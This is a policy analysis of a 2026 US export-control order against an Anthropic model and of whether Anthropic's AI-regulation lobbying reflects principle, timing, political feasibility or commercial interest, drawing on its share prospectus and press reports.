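The government's best argument may be that distillation makes access to a model a little like a transfer of its technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in the form a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work out the original code from it.

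The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because it doubted that BIS could control foreign access over a network. If the bill becomes law and covers models as well as chips, it would give Commerce a firmer basis for another order like the one in June.

Physical chips raise few of these problems, because the government can stop a shipment to Shenzhen without taking anything from a customer in Texas.

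### Who decides, and who can object

Days before the order, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Its version would have worked very differently:

| | Lutnick's order | Anthropic's proposal, with its optional protections |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | An agency, which would have to go to court |
| Evidence | An unpublished government assessment, after Amazon's warning | The company's published tests and an independent evaluator's review |
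| Other models with the same abilities | Left alone | Treated alike |
| Emergencies | In force until the secretary lifts it | A temporary order that lapses unless a judge upholds it |
| Appeal | No set procedure | A fast appeal |

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the procedure before a House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI makes such assessments. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed this order, and said the law didn't require them to.

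Courts offer only limited protection. The export-control act that lets BIS skip public comment also exempts its decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, according to the text on govinfo. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on those grounds on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so there was no longer an order for the judge to block.

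The emergency provision in Anthropic's proposal would still have let the government take Fable 5 down on that Friday afternoon. The government would then have had to convince a judge, and explain why it had left eight other models alone if they could write the same code. Amazon, which has a stake in Anthropic, could not have served as the evaluator, because the proposal excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company. That stake does make Amazon's warning more credible, since Amazon stood to lose money from the shutdown.

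In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for much of the information missing from the order: what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted.

### A warning to other companies

Ten days before the export-control order, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In July Kessler told the House committee that if companies didn't follow this voluntary route, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The scheme is voluntary mostly in name, because the June order gave companies reason to believe him.

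Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was blunter in October. When The Information asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issues export controls, but Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force and handles its relations with the AI companies.

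Michael cited the limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s, though, American companies could sell strong encryption at home and a weaker version abroad. The June order didn't give Anthropic that option. Michael also presented the controls as a way to make companies cooperate, whereas Lutnick had justified them by the risk of foreign spying. If the controls depend on cooperation, a company on bad terms with the White House is more likely to face them than one on good terms, even if its model is safer.

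The administration had much more power over American AI companies than its hands-off language suggested, and it needed no new law to use it. People who want the state to be able to stop a dangerous model can take encouragement from how the government stopped a model in an afternoon and got better safeguards within three weeks. But it moved that fast by skipping the steps that would have shown whether the model was dangerous.

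The affair has no bearing on whether withholding chips slows China down. If anything, BIS was less active abroad. As of July, it had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. At the same time, it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

Chip controls, however, rest on the same discretion. The commerce secretary can block a chip sale by private letter, but can also approve one that Anthropic opposes. Anthropic itself was the target of such a letter in June. The three export-control bills it supports would limit the secretary's discretion over chips and chipmaking machines, but would not change the secretary's power over models.

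## Principle, timing or interest: explanations of the contrast

From early 2025 until the spring of 2026, Anthropic wanted a legal limit on China's computing power but asked for little more than disclosure rules at home. Its leaders may have cared more about who holds powerful AI than about how fast it arrives. They may have wanted domestic rules only as strict as the evidence supported. They may also have asked only for what politicians would accept, or for what was good for business. These explanations predict different behaviour, so Anthropic's conduct since 2023 can help show which is right.

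### What each explanation predicts

If Amodei mainly cares who holds powerful AI, Anthropic should press for chip controls whatever the White House thinks of them, want data centres in America and accept the loss of Chinese customers. It should also resist slowing American developers while China could use the time to catch up. His writing fits this explanation. In his June essay, he rejected treating AI as a matter of trade policy, in which the goal is to spread American technology around the world, and compared AI to nuclear weapons. He also worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust entirely to governments or companies, which is a reason for some checks at home.

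Anthropic's mild requests on laboratory security in 2025 don't fit this principle, because a thief who copies a frontier model has the same model as the company that built it.

If timing is the explanation, Anthropic's requests should become stricter as evidence of danger builds up, and from 2025 onwards they did. The company asked for disclosure in 2025, for mandatory tests after Mythos Preview proved very good at hacking, and for slower progress after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei still reasons this way. He wrote in June that AI might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material and need harsher rules, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

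In 2023, Amodei asked for mandatory tests that could keep a model off the market, even though models were far weaker then and the evidence of danger was thinner. This fits the timing explanation only if "evidence" includes evidence about the rules themselves. Amodei does say that Anthropic learned from its own safety policy how easily a fixed list of requirements goes wrong.

If Anthropic asked for what was politically possible, it would ask for more when politicians were willing and less when they weren't. Amodei wrote that transparency laws and chip controls "felt like all that was possible", because most policymakers and companies saw AI as a mundane technology and preferred to leave it alone. That could explain why Anthropic asked for less in 2025 than in 2023. It doesn't explain why Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken a strict bill they were considering in 2024. Anthropic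 also didn't limit itself to easy requests on chips. It kept objecting to sales of the H20 and H200 when the president was approving them, although the controls had support from both parties in Congress.

A leaked draft bill is better evidence that Anthropic asks for less than it wants. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had given the draft to a few congressional offices, and that safety advocates complained in October 2026 that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were so new that the federal affairs team was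 still working out whether they could be written into law.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a draft bill is an opening offer, so a mild one shows what the company would settle for. He is right about how negotiations work, but a company might make a mild offer either because it expects Congress to reject a strict one or because a strict one would cost it money, and the draft alone can't show which.

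If Anthropic follows its commercial interest, it should support rules that burden other companies more than Anthropic. Chip controls seem to fit this pattern, since they burden Nvidia and Chinese developers, while a domestic cap on compute would burden Anthropic. How well they fit depends on where Anthropic gets its chips and how it uses them.

### What Anthropic stands to gain from chip controls

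Anthropic rents most of its computing power from large cloud companies, using chips that include Nvidia's and Google's. Those companies can't buy the chips that go to China. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that US export controls had already affected how the world's chip supply is divided and that further changes could affect the price of computing power.

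Nvidia used to earn 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If its output stayed fixed and it sold that share elsewhere, its other customers would get between a quarter and a third more chips. OpenAI, Google and every other buyer outside China would share that benefit, so it wouldn't help Anthropic against its closest competitors, which are American.

The controls could also protect Anthropic from Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper than Claude. Zhou reports a warning in the prospectus that companies that distil Claude could launch competing products at lower cost. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, in force since September 2025, is mixed evidence about its motives, because it turned away paying customers but also made copying harder.

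OpenAI has nearly the same interests as Anthropic. It buys chips, sells access to closed models and competes with Chinese developers. Yet OpenAI belongs to ITI, the trade association that Anthropic left because ITI opposed the chip bills. This is weak evidence of what OpenAI wants, since it may value ITI for other reasons. Still, if a chip buyer's self-interest were enough to explain Anthropic's campaign, OpenAI should have joined the campaign too.

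The campaign also carries a risk, because Nvidia is one of Anthropic's investors. Nvidia committed up to $10 billion in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Two months later, Amodei made his North Korea comparison in Davos. Few companies would say that about the business of an investor whose chips were scarce. Anthropic can also use Google's chips, which makes the risk easier to bear.

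### What a domestic cap would cost it

A cap on the share of compute used for research would hurt Anthropic badly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, which puts research at about 80% of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the whole compute bill lower, at $8.9 billion, but agrees that less than a third went to serving customers.

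On Kahn's figures, a 20% cap like Dean and Larsen's would force Anthropic to move about $7.3 billion of computing out of research every six months. To use all of that computing, Anthropic would have to serve customers about four times as much as it does now. The actual shift would be somewhat smaller, because some of that research is about safety and wouldn't count towards the cap.

Anthropic also couldn't save money by using fewer chips. Kahn reports that it has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases, and that it owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. $750 billion is about eleven years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, but many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. A cap on total compute would be worse still, because Anthropic would be paying for chips it could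 not legally use.

A ceiling on single training runs would now restrict Anthropic very little. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a tenth of the ceiling that Aguirre proposes. If Anthropic avoided caps only because they would restrict its own training, it could safely have endorsed his and gained some goodwill among safety advocates. It hasn't, which suggests that it really does doubt that compute is a good measure of danger. In 2025 the same ceiling would have looked restrictive, because Anthropic then expected one frontier model to need five gigawatts of power.

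A leading company's interests are also mixed. A cap on every American developer would slow Anthropic's rivals too, and the leader has the most to gain from keeping everyone in place. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But any such benefit depends on staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November would slow that work.

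### The share listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. The sale came between Amodei's two essays on pacing, so critics asked whether the essays were meant for investors.

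New shareholders have little power to make Anthropic put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

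If Anthropic's policy follows its profits, the founders, not outside investors, are choosing it. Still, the founders face financial pressure. Anthropic told investors that it must increase revenue quickly to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and a long pause in research would make that harder.

Although Anthropic lobbies for AI rules at home, Zhou reports that its prospectus also lists stricter AI regulation in the West as a risk, because competitors in less regulated places could then develop products faster. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so this doesn't show that Anthropic secretly opposes regulation. Still, the risk could make a company that accepts strict rules at home want chip controls on China even more. Amodei's argument that a lead over China gives more time for safety work supports the same two policies, so Anthropic's support for both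 is equally consistent with principle and interest.

### The accusations and Anthropic's replies

Several critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or steering an industry's rules to its own advantage. Nvidia made this accusation in 2025, and in July 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised a similar concern about the largest AI companies and open models.

The investor and podcaster Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar charge after Amodei's September essay. He wrote that Amodei wanted to stop open source and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", according to the Global Times article in People's Daily, which took the remark from the BBC.

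Anthropic's proposals are a poor way to keep small competitors out. Regulatory capture usually works by imposing costs that an established company can afford and a newcomer can't, but the June framework exempts most start-ups, even those with dangerous models. The charge of capture is more plausible for large developers of open models, because strict tests could hurt them. Amodei replied in July that he had never wanted a ban, but that doesn't fully answer the charge.

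Two Chinese academics quoted in the same article emphasized commercial motives more. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and appeal to developers, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains when people think its technology will decide the fate of nations, because governments then treat it as strategic infrastructure, new competitors face higher barriers and its valuation rises.

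Xiao identifies a real interest, though OpenAI shares it. Liu's argument is easier to test. If alarming people raised the share price, the prospectus would have been the obvious place to do it. But Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly there, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones and tries to sound like a normal company. He was criticising Anthropic for this, so he is a more credible witness on the point than its supporters would be.

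Karpf's version of the accusation is the most careful. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. He also argues that Amodei supports regulation only when it favours Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs.

Karpf's argument describes Anthropic's record up to early 2026 well. California's SB 53, for example, required little new from the company. The argument fits later proposals less well. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is at least four times as long as the 14 days that Anthropic now imposes on itself. An agency with the power to stop training could also use that power against Anthropic, and the government had just switched off two of the company's models.

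Quartz similarly called Amodei's January essay possibly sincere but also a positioning statement, partly because Anthropic released a product update on the same day. That is weak evidence, because AI companies release updates often.

Amodei's replies are mostly statements of intent. In September he listed accusations of hype and regulatory capture among the drawbacks of speaking up for regulation, and said Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". In June he wrote that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that he had a duty to warn them. He also gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That is a small sacrifice for the head of a company on its way to a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

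### The predictions against the record

The table shows whether each explanation, taken alone, would have led an observer to expect what Anthropic did. A dash means the explanation predicts nothing definite.

| What Anthropic did | Principle | Timing | Feasibility | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the Senate for mandatory tests (2023) | – | Unexpected | – | Unexpected |
| Asked California to weaken SB 1047 (2024) | – | Expected | Unexpected | Expected |
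| Asked for 50 gigawatts for AI (2025) | Expected | – | Expected | Expected |
| Cut off Chinese-owned customers (2025) | Expected | – | – | – |
| Backed state safety laws (2025–26) | – | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Left ITI over the chip bills (2026) | Expected | – | – | Expected |
| Proposed tests and powers to block models (June 2026) | – | Expected | Expected | – |
| Proposed a legal speed limit (November 2026) | Unexpected | Expected | – | – |
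| Delayed its next training run (November 2026) | Unexpected | Expected | – | Unexpected |

The state laws are weaker evidence of independence than they may appear, because OpenAI also supported the New York and Illinois laws. The companies divided more clearly over a Massachusetts bill that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over the bill. Anthropic presumably supports it, although the company proposed such assessments only every six months in its June framework.

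Leaving ITI is also less impressive than it sounds. An unpopular position is good evidence of principle only if the company loses something by holding it, and Anthropic has benefited from being unpopular with its peers. Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it wants to hire. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, noted in July that Anthropic was still the world's most valuable start-up, though it stood alone in nearly every policy fight.

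The training delay is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later Anthropic announced the delay and the transfer of staff to safety work. The delay was less of a sacrifice because Anthropic had already collected the $81.3 billion, its share price rose on the news and other research continued. But a company that cared only about profit would have had little reason to delay when its main American rivals were at most a few months behind.

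The explanation from principle has the opposite difficulty. Someone who cares mainly about keeping AI out of authoritarian hands shouldn't want to slow the democracies down. In January 2026 Amodei still called a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he wanted one. The change makes sense if he had come to think that an American company might lose control of its own AI, since keeping chips out of China wouldn't protect against that. On this reading, he kept the same principle but new evidence changed his view of what it required.

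Political feasibility explains the least by itself. It can't account for Anthropic's resistance to SB 1047 or for steps that need no law. It better explains why Anthropic's draft bill was milder than Amodei's essays.

Nobody can tell from the public record how much each motive contributed to the shift in 2026, because several things changed at about the same time and any one of them could explain the whole sequence of proposals. Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack made the danger more concrete. Amodei noticed in June that policymakers had become more open to acting. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion in November, giving it more to protect and more money to spend on safety.

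The contrast of 2025 is just as hard to attribute to one motive. Chip controls fit Amodei's view of China, required no knowledge of which safety tests work, had support in both parties and put most of the cost on other companies. A domestic cap would have slowed the country he wanted to lead, had little evidence behind it, faced an administration that wanted faster growth, and threatened Anthropic's research. Any one of these motives alone would probably have led Anthropic to the same choice.

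The motives may also influence one another. People who run a fast-growing company find it easier to believe, even sincerely, that the world is safer with their company in the lead. Karpf similarly warns that good intentions bend in predictable ways. It would be a fairer test of Anthropic's motives if the company fell behind OpenAI or Google. A company that cared only about its position would then want to drop the speed limit and catch up, while one that feared losing control of AI would still want the limit.
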